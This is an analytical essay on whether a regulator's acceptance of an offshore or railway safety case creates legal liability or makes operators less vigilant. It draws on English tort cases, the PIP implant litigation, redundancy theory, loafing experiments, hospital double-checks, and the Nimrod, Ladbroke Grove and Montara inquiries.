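In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), two police officers tried to arrest a suspected drug dealer on a busy street, and the men fell on an elderly woman in the struggle. The police were liable because the officers' own actions had injured her. In *N v Poole Borough Council* (2019), a council had housed a mother and her two sons near a family that harassed them for years. The boys argued that social workers should have protected them. The Supreme Court held that the council had not caused the harassment, and that it had not taken on a duty of care simply by investigating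 and monitoring the boys' situation under its statutory powers.

*Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley* (2024) is the most useful of these decisions for thinking about acceptance. A driver named Kendall crashed after skidding on black ice and began warning other motorists. The police arrived, put up a sign and cleared the debris, and Kendall left in an ambulance. The police then took down their sign and left with the ice still on the road. Soon afterwards two cars collided there, killing both drivers. Tindall's widow lost because the police had left the road no more dangerous than they found it. The result would have been different if the police had known, or ought to have known, that their arrival had stopped Kendall from protecting others, but her claim did not set out facts to support that.

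Suppose that an HSE assessor had both the cable drawing and the module plan for Platform A and carelessly failed to compare them. The families' lawyer would argue that HSE made matters worse, because the platform could not lawfully operate until HSE accepted the safety case. Without that acceptance, the platform would have produced no oil or gas and there would have been no explosion. HSE's lawyer would reply that the operator put the cable in the wrong place, and that the ban on operating without acceptance was a protection for workers that HSE had failed to use properly.

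The families' lawyer compares what happened with what would have happened if HSE had refused the case. HSE's lawyer compares it with a world without HSE, in which the operator would have started up with the same misplaced cable. The court in *Tindall* made the second kind of comparison. It compared the icy road after the police left with the road before they came, and did not count the removal of the sign against them. By analogy, lifting the ban on operating returns workers to the danger they would have faced without a regulator. A careless acceptance therefore probably counts as a failure to protect, though a court could reasonably object that Parliament meant the ban to be the normal state of affairs.

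The families could still try the exceptions. In *Robinson*, Lord Reed adopted a list from an article by Stelios Tofaris and Sandy Steel, under which someone may have to protect another person from a danger they did not create if they:

- have taken on responsibility for protecting that person;
- have done something that prevents somebody else from protecting them;
- have a special level of control over the source of the danger; or
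- have a status that obliges them to protect that person.

Control looks like the families' most promising argument, because the platform needs HSE's permission to operate and HSE can stop it later. But *Gorringe* makes it hard to derive a duty from a power alone, and the power to forbid an activity is weaker than day-to-day control of the equipment. If the families argued that HSE had taken on responsibility, HSE would point to its guidance, where it says that acceptance does not guarantee safety. And Mr Justice Morland had already refused to find that HSE's status as regulator gave it a general duty.

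The families might rely on the exception about preventing someone else from giving protection if acceptance leads operators to stop checking and HSE ought to know that it does. They could argue that HSE had removed a protection workers would otherwise have had. A court would probably answer that acceptance prevents nobody from checking, and that the operator had a legal duty to keep doing so. The families would also need evidence that operators do check less after acceptance.

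HSE's position is worse if the assessor did more than miss the mistake. If the operator had routed the cable safely and the assessor had insisted on moving it into the compression module, HSE would have introduced a new danger. In *Harris*, Sir Richard Scott said he would not rule out a negligence claim where an inspector's requirement created a new risk. An assessor who notices the misplaced cable and accepts the safety case anyway falls between these cases. This is closer to what Thames Trains alleged, and much more blameworthy than an oversight, but after *Poole* knowledge of a danger does not by itself create a duty.

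*Perrett* is hard to fit into this scheme, since the inspector did not build the aircraft or choose its gearbox. A court could explain the case on the basis that he took on responsibility for the passenger's safety when he examined and certified that particular aircraft, or it could decide that the case would come out differently today. Either way, *Perrett* is weak support for a claim against an official who accepted a written argument.

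Human rights law is another route to liability. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life after methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum below. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier. Since October 2000, a year after Ladbroke Grove, the Human Rights Act 1998 has let victims bring similar claims against British public bodies. They generally have to show that the authority knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to life. Victims could meet this test if an assessor saw the misplaced cable, but it would be much harder to meet if the assessor had simply misread a drawing.

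### What would count as careless

Even if HSE owed a duty of care, the families would have to show that a reasonably competent assessor would have found the mistake. HSE's procedure sets out which parts specialists should assess and allows them to skip material HSE has accepted before, so an assessor could follow it carefully and never see the cable drawing.

The Selby rail crash of 2001 illustrates this second hurdle, although it had nothing to do with safety cases. A driver fell asleep, and his Land Rover left the motorway and rolled onto the railway in front of a train. His insurers, who had paid out £22 million, sought a contribution from the Department of Transport because it had not built a longer safety fence. They failed because the department had not been negligent, according to LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure* (2003).

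American courts have dealt more directly with officials who check only a sample of a manufacturer's work. In *United States v Varig Airlines* (1984), families sued the government for certifying a Boeing 707 with a defective waste bin, after a lavatory fire killed most of the people on board. The Supreme Court rejected the claim under a statutory exception that protects officials' policy choices. The aviation regulator had chosen to leave primary responsibility for safety with the manufacturer and to spot-check its work, and the Court held that judges should not second-guess that choice.

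The exception does not cover officials who skip a step that the rules require. In *Berkovitz v United States* (1988), a baby caught polio from a vaccine that the government had licensed. His parents alleged that officials had issued the licence without first receiving required test data. The Court let the claim proceed because an official has no policy choice to make when the rules prescribe what to do. A British court would reach that result by different reasoning, but in either country an assessor who skipped a compulsory step would be harder to defend than one who checked a sample and missed something.

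There is also a practical objection that liability could make regulators too cautious. After *Harris*, an inspector who is too strict owes the business nothing. If an inspector who is too lenient had to compensate the victims, inspectors could protect themselves by refusing or delaying approval. This might save some lives, but the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce was already complaining of excessive caution in a system where radiation victims cannot sue the regulator at all. The objection is plausible, though judges have mostly asserted it without evidence of how inspectors behave.

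### The certifier of the breast implants

The most important recent litigation against an outside reviewer concerns a private company, the German firm TÜV Rheinland. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. European law required PIP to have its design file and quality system checked by a "notified body", an independent organisation that a government designates and the manufacturer chooses and pays. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, and hid the industrial silicone when its auditors visited. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. PIP collapsed, leaving hundreds of thousands of women around the world with its implants and little prospect of compensation from the company, and many of them sued TÜV Rheinland.

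Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000, arguing that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had visited without warning, tested the implants or looked at PIP's business records. The German courts referred her case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) that a notified body has no general obligation to do any of these things. But if it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps necessary to find out whether it does. The Court held that whether a patient could claim damages for a breach depends on national law.

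Schmitt lost in Germany later that year. In another patient's case in 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015, and the country's highest civil court overturned that reversal in 2018 and sent the case to Paris. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent and upheld the claims of some of the women. TÜV has maintained throughout that it did its job properly and was itself a victim of PIP's fraud.

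Both the European ruling and Mr Justice Morland's make the reviewer's position depend heavily on the warning signs it had. That seems sensible, because a reviewer that had to suspect every document would end up repeating the operator's work, but one that could ignore obvious signs of danger would be of little use. The comparison with HSE is limited, because TÜV earned fees from a client that could have chosen a competitor, and the French and German courts were not applying the English rules about failing to protect.

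### Blame without damages

A public inquiry can criticise a regulator without asking whether it owed anyone a duty of care. The Inquiries Act 2005 bars inquiries held under it from ruling on civil or criminal liability, but expressly allows them to find facts from which liability might be inferred. Lord Cullen also conducted the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, in which he criticised HSE's Railway Inspectorate as well as the companies. HSE therefore had to answer publicly for its inaction at the junction, but seems to have paid no damages for it.

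A regulator may also lose responsibility for an industry's safety. The Department of Energy handed offshore safety over to HSE in 1991, on Lord Cullen's recommendation after Piper Alpha. Railway safety moved from HSE to the Office of Rail Regulation in 2006, though ministers had wider reasons for that reorganisation. Prosecution is less of a threat, because under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 a public authority cannot commit the offence through a careless statutory inspection unless it was also the victim's employer or occupied the premises.

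### Who ends up paying

If a court did find HSE liable for carelessly accepting a safety case, that liability would be in addition to the operator's. The operator would still owe its workers the same duty, and the families could still recover full damages from the operator.

If a court holds the regulator partly liable, however, some of the cost shifts from the operator to the public. Suppose the families' losses come to £10 million and the court puts HSE's share at 20 per cent. The families still receive £10 million, but the operator pays £8 million and taxpayers pay the other £2 million.

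If the operator is bankrupt and uninsured, the families can claim the whole £10 million from HSE, however small HSE's share of the blame. This is roughly why TÜV mattered so much to PIP's patients. The operator saves nothing, because it could not have paid anyway. Whether the regulator's liability relieves the operator therefore depends more on whether the operator can still pay than on how badly the regulator behaved.

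## Why acceptance could make an operator less careful

An operator keeps its legal duty when HSE accepts its safety case, and acceptance gives it little protection in court. It might still look less hard for flaws afterwards, which is what the Robens committee feared from licensing. The argument that it does so has four premises:

- The operator's staff learn that the regulator has accepted the safety case.
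- They treat acceptance as evidence that the installation is safe.
- They therefore put less effort into looking for flaws.
- The regulator's review does not catch enough flaws to make up for this.

### Objections to each premise

The company certainly knows that HSE has accepted its safety case, but individual engineers and technicians check the drawings. The person who maintains the fire pumps may never have read the safety case or the acceptance letter, though he knows the platform is running and probably knows that it could not run if HSE had refused to accept the case. The assumption that people know about the acceptance is therefore safest for the managers and safety engineers who deal with the regulator.

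Staff are right to treat acceptance as some evidence of safety. The danger is that they overestimate how thorough the review was, as people in the industry who call an accepted case "approved" may do. Suppose that one safety case in five contains a serious flaw, and that assessors notice such a flaw half the time. If they raise nothing about a case, the chance that it is flawed falls from 20 per cent to 11 per cent. If they notice only one flaw in five, it falls to about 17 per cent. An operator that believes they notice four in five will put the chance below 5 per cent.

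The most disputed claim is that staff search less for problems after the case is accepted. They and the company still have reasons to search, because a fire could trap offshore workers and destroy the platform, and the law requires a thorough review of the case every five years. Searching less might also be sensible in some cases. If specialists have just gone through the explosion analysis, an engineer may do more good by inspecting valves than by reading the analysis again. Spending less time on the document reduces vigilance only if that time goes to something other than safety.

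The last premise compares the number of flaws the operator stops catching with the number the regulator catches instead. People who worry about complacency often ignore the flaws the regulator catches, while people who favour more review often assume that the operator's effort stays the same.

### Four mechanisms

Acceptance could reduce care in at least four ways, which call for different remedies.

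Engineers may *write for the reader*, concentrating on the questions an assessor is likely to ask, because they know who will assess the safety case and can study the published assessment principles. They might work as hard as ever and still leave the fire-pump cable unchecked because assessors never ask about cables. This requires a reader with known preferences but not a formal acceptance decision, so it could also affect the safety reports of onshore chemical plants.

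*Diffusion of responsibility* occurs when two checkers each do less because the other is also checking. Even a conscientious engineer can let a small doubt about a drawing go because HSE's specialists will look at it, while a conscientious specialist passes over the same drawing on the assumption that the operator has checked it.

An operator might take less care because it expects HSE to share the blame for an accident, even if it knows how little HSE checked. Economists call this *moral hazard*: taking less care because somebody else will bear some of the consequences. British law gives the operator little reason to expect that acceptance will reduce the damages or fines it pays, although it might hope for less criticism at a public inquiry. The incentive would be stronger under a rule like the American one that protected Medtronic from claims over its catheter.

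Finally, staff may believe the regulator's limited review was a full one. Unlike moral hazard, this is an honest mistake, and accurate information about the review's scope should correct it.

| Mechanism | When care falls | What should restore it | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing for the reader | While the operator prepares the case | Assessors choose topics unpredictably | Flaws cluster in subjects that assessors rarely raise, with or without formal acceptance |
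| Diffusion of responsibility | Whenever staff think somebody else is checking the same thing | One named person answers for each check | Care falls on the parts that staff know an assessor is reading and holds up elsewhere |
| Moral hazard | Once the company expects to share blame or cost | Lawmakers remove the protection or raise the penalty | Care changes when the liability rules change, though the review stays the same |
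| Over-reading | After acceptance | The regulator states what it did and did not examine | Care recovers on the unexamined parts once staff see that statement |

A regulator such as HSE could test for over-reading at little expense. It could send a randomly chosen half of operators a list of the parts of their safety cases that its specialists had assessed, then count the flaws each group found for itself in the parts that had not been assessed. If the operators with the list found more, over-reading had probably been making operators less careful. If the list made no difference, moral hazard would remain a possibility. The list might even make staff less careful with the assessed parts, through diffusion of responsibility, because they would know for certain that somebody else had read them.

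### How much lost care a review can replace

Let *e* be the probability that the operator catches a particular flaw, and *r* the probability that the regulator catches it. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that both miss it is

(1 − *e*)(1 − *r*).

An operator that catches 90 per cent of flaws on its own misses 10 per cent. Add a regulator that catches half, and only 5 per cent get through, provided the operator works as hard as before. If the operator relaxes, its catch rate falls to some lower value, *e*′. The review stops helping when the two of them together miss as much as the operator used to miss alone:

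(1 − *e*′)(1 − *r*) = 1 − *e*, so *e*′ = 1 − (1 − *e*)/(1 − *r*).

With *e* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.5, this gives 0.8. If the operator goes from catching 90 per cent of flaws to catching 80 per cent, the drop cancels the benefit of the review, and any further drop makes the platform less safe than it would be without a regulator. With a lighter review, where *r* is 0.2, the break-even point is 0.875, so a drop of only 2.5 percentage points cancels the benefit.

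| Regulator catches | Break-even for an operator that caught 90% alone | Break-even for an operator that caught 99% alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.5% | 98.75% |
| 50% | 80% | 98% |
| 80% | 50% | 95% |

A very careful operator can cancel the benefit of review with a smaller drop in performance. If it catches 99 per cent of flaws alone, a fall to 98 per cent cancels the benefit of a review that catches half of the flaws the operator misses. Whatever the starting point, the operator's misses can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*) before the benefit disappears, where *r* is the share of those misses that the regulator catches. They can double if the regulator catches half, but can rise by only a quarter if it catches a fifth.

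These figures assume independence, which overstates how much the regulator catches. Suppose there are 100 flaws and the operator misses ten. An independent regulator with a catch rate of one half would find five of them. But six of the ten may be out of its reach, because they lie in drawings kept onshore or in a leak rate that only the operator could check. The regulator then finds half of the other four, and eight flaws survive. It catches only one in five of the flaws the operator missed, however well it does on flaws the operator has already fixed. If the extra flaws that a relaxed operator lets through are of the same kind, the break-even point rises from 0.8 to 0.875. If the regulator misses everything the careful operator used to miss, any drop in the operator's care increases the number of surviving flaws unless the regulator catches every additional one.

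Offshore operators can make minor changes to an installation without resubmitting the safety case, so *r* is close to zero for a flaw introduced this way, at least until an inspector visits. If acceptance makes staff less attentive to everyday changes, the original review cannot catch the flaws they miss, because it took place before those changes.

Nobody seems to have measured *e* or *r* for safety cases. A regulator would struggle to do so because it cannot count the flaws that everybody missed. It could, with the operator's consent, plant known errors in a draft case and see who found them. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans.

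### Sagan and the limits of redundancy

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made the best-known version of the argument that more safeguards can mean less safety. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could increase the risks it was meant to reduce. Engineers call the use of spare components redundancy. When the components fail independently, engineers can multiply their failure rates, so two brake circuits that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred. In passages reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan gives three reasons why redundancy can go wrong.

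An extra component can destroy the others, which Sagan calls a common-mode error. Another jet engine may keep an aircraft flying if the rest fail, but it could also explode and destroy them. People can also shirk because they know that a backup exists, a problem that arises with guards and government agencies but not with brake circuits. Finally, organisations can overcompensate, using the added safety as a reason to run greater risks. Sagan's main example is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Managers were reassured by a second rubber seal, but the cold had weakened both seals. Diane Vaughan had earlier attributed the decision to launch to NASA's rules and engineering culture.

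Shirking applies most directly to a regulator and an operator, since it is another name for diffusion of responsibility. An operator would be overcompensating if, for example, it ran its platform at higher pressure because HSE had accepted the safety case. This resembles moral hazard, but it can happen even if the operator expects to bear the whole cost of an accident. A common-mode error is harder to picture, but the nearest case would be an assessor insisting on a change that introduced a new flaw.

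Don Norman, who writes about design and human error, took the point about shirking further in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). He noted that more than 100 people had reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. He suspected that nobody noticed partly because there were so many reviewers, and thought that fewer people would have had a better chance of catching the mistake. He did not compare Genesis with a spacecraft that fewer people had reviewed.

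Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, replied to Sagan in the same journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each guard added lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so with six guards each one's effectiveness is zero. Bunn pointed out that no public data supported this assumption. When he instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added, the force's overall effectiveness rose well above Sagan's peak and never collapsed. With a factor of 0.95, it soon reached nearly 100 per cent.

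Even on Sagan's assumption, adding a second guard raises combined effectiveness from 75 to 84 per cent (1 − 0.4²), although each guard is then only 60 per cent effective. Effectiveness starts to fall with the third guard, but only slightly until the fourth. An operator and a regulator are two checkers, so a regulator's critics can draw less support from Sagan's figures than his conclusion suggests. Counting the independent verifier, the internal reviewers and the nuclear safety committee as well would make the figures look worse.

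Bunn also argued that adding people can make the existing ones more effective. Some guards had told investigators that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and reinforcements might persuade them to stay. A company's safety engineers could benefit similarly from a regulator. An engineer who wants to delay production to reroute a cable is more likely to persuade the platform manager if she can say that HSE will ask about it.

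Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's three reasons on a computer. In the simulation, adding guards made the system less secure when it made infiltration by terrorists easier, while shirking mainly wasted effort and worsened the infiltration problem. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so evidence about how much people actually shirk has to come from observing them.

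### Experiments on shared checking

Social loafing is when people make less effort on a shared task than they would alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether it happens when the partner is a robot. They asked 42 students in Berlin to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards, which took about 90 minutes. Half worked alone. The others saw boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected already, with red marks around the defects. The researchers had scripted these marks.

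The robot marked defects perfectly for the first three-quarters of the session, then missed five in the last quarter. Students working alone found 4.2 of these five on average, while students working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered almost all of each image, spent about the same time on it, rated their own effort similarly, and said they felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working after the robot looked at the images but paid less attention to what they saw.

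If that is right, managers might not notice a loss of vigilance by counting the hours spent on a review and the pages signed off, or by asking staff whether they felt responsible. But the finding is fragile, because it rests on five defects per person and the difference appears to be statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction.

The drop corresponds to a fall in *e* from 0.84 to 0.66, and a regulator would have to catch about 53 per cent of flaws to make up for it. The robot did more than that, marking 91 of the 96 defects. As long as the students left its correct marks in place, each student and robot together missed fewer than two of the 96, while students working alone missed about a fifth. The experiment therefore demonstrates loafing and also shows how much a very good partner can help, but nobody would expect a regulator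 that samples documents to find 95 per cent of the flaws.

The students in that experiment worked after their partner, whereas an operator works both before and after the regulator. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, compared the two positions. Participants searched simulated mammograms for a rare letter E among similar-looking Fs. Some worked alone, some believed a partner would check the images after them, and some believed a partner had already checked them. Cymek calculated team scores by combining the results of people who thought they had a partner.

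In her first experiment, with 60 people, partners could not see each other's results, and nobody loafed. Teams found 71 per cent of the targets and people working alone found 40 per cent, so the teams did slightly better than two people searching independently would have.

In her second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector could see marks that supposedly came from the first. The marks were again scripted and reliable until the last quarter, when they disappeared.

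| | Alone | Checking first | Checking second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Targets found in the last quarter, out of nine | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| False alarms in the whole session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

People who expected a partner to see their work took the longest, and people who could see a partner's work were the quickest. The difference in time between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people working alone. The differences in the number of targets found could be due to chance. Teams still found about twice as many targets as individuals.

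While an operator prepares its safety case, it resembles the person checking first, because it knows that an expert will read the result. After acceptance, it is more like the person checking second. Review might therefore make an operator more careful before submission and less careful afterwards, but the evidence is only suggestive because the groups had about 20 people each.

Cymek reviews earlier experiments that suggest when loafing becomes serious. In one, people checked chemical products while doing two other tasks. Those who could see a reliable partner's results checked much less themselves, though the teams still found more defects than individuals. In another, two people monitored an automated chemical plant at the same time, and each relaxed so much that the pair did not cross-check significantly more than one person. In a third, which involved checking documents for errors, the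 second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a very reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. Busy staff who think highly of their regulator may therefore be the most likely to relax.

### From the laboratory to a company

Companies differ from students in screen-based experiments in ways that could increase or reduce loafing. Loafing is worse when nobody can tell who did what and when both people do the same job. An operator, however, is a named defendant that may have to answer for its own checks in court, and its engineers work on the plant while HSE's assessors read about it. Both differences should reduce loafing, and staff also have more to lose than students working for course credits.

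On the other hand, Cymek and colleagues think the effect could be larger in ordinary work, because people in a laboratory know that researchers are watching them. Their participants spent about an hour with a partner that made no mistakes, whereas a platform might run for ten years without a major accident, giving staff a long and possibly misleading record of success. In a company, one manager's belief that the regulator has dealt with explosions can also change the budget for a whole department, which no experiment on individual searchers measures. The experiments make it plausible that acceptance reduces care, but putting their percentages into the formula would not give a reliable prediction about a platform.

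### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals provide evidence from trained people doing their real jobs. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review from 2026, cites an observational study by Westbrook and colleagues, which found that nurses carried out more than 90 per cent of the required checks but only about 1 per cent of these were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

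*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, describes how a required check can become a formality. The rules required two signatures, and nurses who were short of time and colleagues found ways to get them. The researchers called the process "performative at best". One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole procedure for a dose that had not changed in her last three shifts. The same reasoning could appeal to an engineer carrying out the five-yearly review of an accepted safety case, or to an HSE assessor who may skip the sections that HSE accepted before.

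In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 study of drug safety, staff in a simulated hospital room completed a median of only one of the seven items in a double-check. They knew the exercise was about errors, so lack of motivation probably doesn't fully explain the result. Some may not have known what a proper check involved.

The evidence on double-checking is mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* associates it with a 30 per cent lower risk of omitted doses, but also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that it reduces errors in giving medicines. Many of the studies in that review had not established whether the checks were independent, so they could not distinguish between double-checking being ineffective and staff not following the procedure.

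Limiting the number of checks may help. In a survey of Italian neonatal units, *Medical error in neonatal units* found that double-checking the preparation of only high-alert drugs, those most likely to do serious harm, detected errors more effectively than double-checking every drug, though the units may have differed in other ways. Similarly, a regulator that examines a few dangerous subjects properly might do more good than one that skims everything, especially if it tells the operator which subjects it left out.

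Evidence from hospitals, where a second nurse double-checks medication doses, tells us more about routine checking than about regulatory acceptance. The second nurse is a colleague with the same training who may already have seen the first nurse's answer, and neither has a regulator's power to shut down an operation. The need for independent checking carries over best, because an assessor who starts from the operator's calculation is in a similar position to a nurse who starts from her colleague's dose.

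### When scrutiny makes people more careful

People who expect to justify themselves to a critic may look for the weak points in their own reasoning first. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied accountability since the 1980s, calls this pre-emptive self-criticism. If expecting an assessor has this effect, *e* rises before the review begins. Suppose that an operator would catch 90 per cent of flaws without a regulator, and that the prospect of review raises this to 95 per cent. With a light review that catches one in five of the remaining flaws, 4 per cent get through, compared with 8 per cent without the extra preparation. Expecting the review would then remove more flaws (5 per cent of the total) than the review itself (1 per cent).

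Accountability does not always work this way. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and asked when accountability reduces bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes bias worse. They concluded that self-critical thinking is most likely when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience that:

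- has views they do not know;
- cares about accuracy;
- cares more about how they reached a judgement than about a particular result;
- is reasonably well informed; and
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

HSE and ONR meet several of these conditions. Their specialists are well informed, have legal authority to ask questions, and assess the operator's reasoning. EDF's fuller earthquake argument for Hunterston B is the kind of improvement such scrutiny should produce.

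The condition that the audience's views be unknown is harder to meet. In one of Tetlock's 1983 studies, summarised in Psych Safety's *Accountability*, people who had to answer to someone they knew to be liberal or conservative shifted their stated views towards that person's and thought no more deeply. People who did not know their audience's opinions kept their own position and thought about it in a more complex way. An experienced safety manager has a fair idea of what the regulator likes, and so can write the safety case to suit.

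In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) found that accountability could push working professionals, too, towards whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. She ran a simulated meeting about advertising copy with staff from several agencies, and accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information. Writing advertising copy is very different from operating an oil platform, although both involve specialists trying to please someone who can reject their work.

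A company is entitled to know what the law expects of it, so regulators cannot keep their standards secret. They could, however, publish the standard without revealing which parts of a safety case their specialists will examine closely. That would give operators a reason to prepare every part carefully, but it would also make the regulator's timetable somewhat less predictable.

The condition about timing is harder to meet after acceptance. In a Tetlock study based on a murder trial, people handled the evidence better only if they knew before seeing it that they would have to account for their judgments. People who have to account for a decision that has already turned out badly tend to justify themselves. An operator designing a new platform can expect review from the start, but one that has held an accepted safety case for five years has a decision to defend. An engineer who then finds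 that the fire-pump cable runs through the compression module has to tell her managers that the case they submitted was wrong, and they may have to explain to HSE why nobody noticed.

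## Evidence from accidents, inquiries and inspections

Accident inquiries can demand documents and question the people who signed them, so they come closer than laboratory experiments to showing how a company behaves after spending years on a safety case. But an inquiry nearly always finds somebody who failed to check something, and hindsight makes the missed check look obvious. After the end of November 1995, no offshore installation in British waters could lawfully operate without an accepted safety case, so acceptance preceded almost every later accident there, as well as all the years without one.

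Four questions help to decide whether an accident is evidence that acceptance reduces vigilance:

- Did somebody formally accept or sign off the operator's safety argument?
- Did the operator rely on that decision?
- Did the operator's own checking fall afterwards?
- Would its checking have fallen anyway, for instance because money was short?

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a duct that carried very hot air from the engines. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent one would have found the danger and prevented the accident.

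BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, drew up the safety case with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

According to passages reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The hot-air duct was in both groups. But at handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the work properly and that they could sign it off.

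Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod safety case found that the project team had given the work to a fairly junior person, had not read BAE's reports carefully, and later classed the fire risk from the duct as tolerable. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading the reports at all.

None of these organisations was an outside regulator. The project team was BAE's customer and had the job of keeping the aircraft flying, and QinetiQ was working for the project team. The accident is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a body like HSE accepts a safety case, but better evidence about reviewers. A reviewer who hasn't read a document catches none of its flaws, so nothing makes up for any care the author drops because a reviewer exists.

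The complacency also came before the sign-off. Haddon-Cave blamed "a widespread assumption by those involved that the Nimrod was 'safe anyway'" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years (quoted in Bruxelles2, 2009). People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. The sign-off may have strengthened their belief by recording that somebody had checked. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call, yet the project team still went on to class the fire risk as tolerable. But a team that had trusted the aircraft for decades might have done the same without a safety case to sign.

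In the extracts published in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave also describes financial pressures and cuts that drove one reorganisation after another while the team was preparing the safety case. He listed common faults of safety cases as well. Authors write them to give the desired answer, auditors look at how the document was produced and ignore its content, and the finished document goes on a shelf, which is the only one of these faults that occurs after acceptance.

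Haddon-Cave wanted both a stronger reviewer and clearer responsibility on the operating side. In December 2009 he welcomed the ministry's decision to accept 80 of his 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority, a new structure of duty holders and a new approach to safety cases. He did not conclude that the armed forces would be more careful with less review.

### Who trusted whom on the railways

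Lord Cullen reported on the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in two parts, both in 2001. The first dealt with the crash and the second with how Britain regulated railway safety. Under an unusual arrangement set up by regulations made in 1994, HSE accepted Railtrack's safety case, and Railtrack accepted those of the train companies that used its tracks, including Thames Trains. Critics saw a conflict of interest because Railtrack earned much of its income by charging these companies for access.

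The clearest evidence of misplaced reliance concerned the regulator. In the first part of his report, Lord Cullen attributed the Railway Inspectorate's failure to do more at the junction to a lack of resources, a lack of vigour in pursuing issues, and too much trust in the duty holders. The Robens committee had feared the reverse from licensing, but here the authority left too much to the operators. Inspectors who believe that the duty holder is responsible can justify looking less closely.

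Railtrack's conduct is poor evidence that acceptance made it careless. Drivers had passed the signal at red eight times in the six years before the crash, and the company had not dealt with the problem. Railtrack had an accepted safety case for its network as a whole, but it knew that HSE had never approved the new signalling at the junction. If official approval made the company careless, it should have been most careful about equipment that lacked approval.

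At the end of 2000, before Lord Cullen's second report came out, the government transferred the job of accepting train companies' safety cases from Railtrack to HSE. Lord Cullen did not propose to abandon safety cases or their acceptance. The main new institutions he proposed were an independent body to investigate accidents and an industry body to look after safety standards, and Britain now has both. In 2006 safety certificates and authorisations replaced railway safety cases, partly to implement a European directive. Railway companies still need a favourable decision before they can operate, though the regulator now concentrates on their safety management systems.

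Railway safety in Britain did not obviously suffer in the years when safety cases required acceptance. Andrew Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, compared accidents after privatisation with the number expected from earlier trends. He found no evidence that safety had deteriorated, and the figures were compatible with an improvement. Safety cases were introduced with privatisation in 1994, so his comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. It does make a large, general loss of vigilance less likely, unless other improvements offset it.

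### The Montara blowout

At Montara the regulator approved a plan it should have rejected, and the head of the inquiry thought the regulator's lax oversight had made the operator worse. No other major inquiry has come so close to finding that a regulator's behaviour made an operator less careful.

On 21 August 2009, oil and gas burst out of the H1 well at the Montara platform in the Timor Sea, about 250 kilometres off the coast of north-west Australia. All 69 people on the platform and the drilling rig escaped, but the well flowed for just over ten weeks. The operator was PTTEP Australasia, a subsidiary of a Thai oil company. A national authority supervised occupational safety on the installation, but the Northern Territory's resources department oversaw the wells and had to approve the operator's well plans and drilling programmes.

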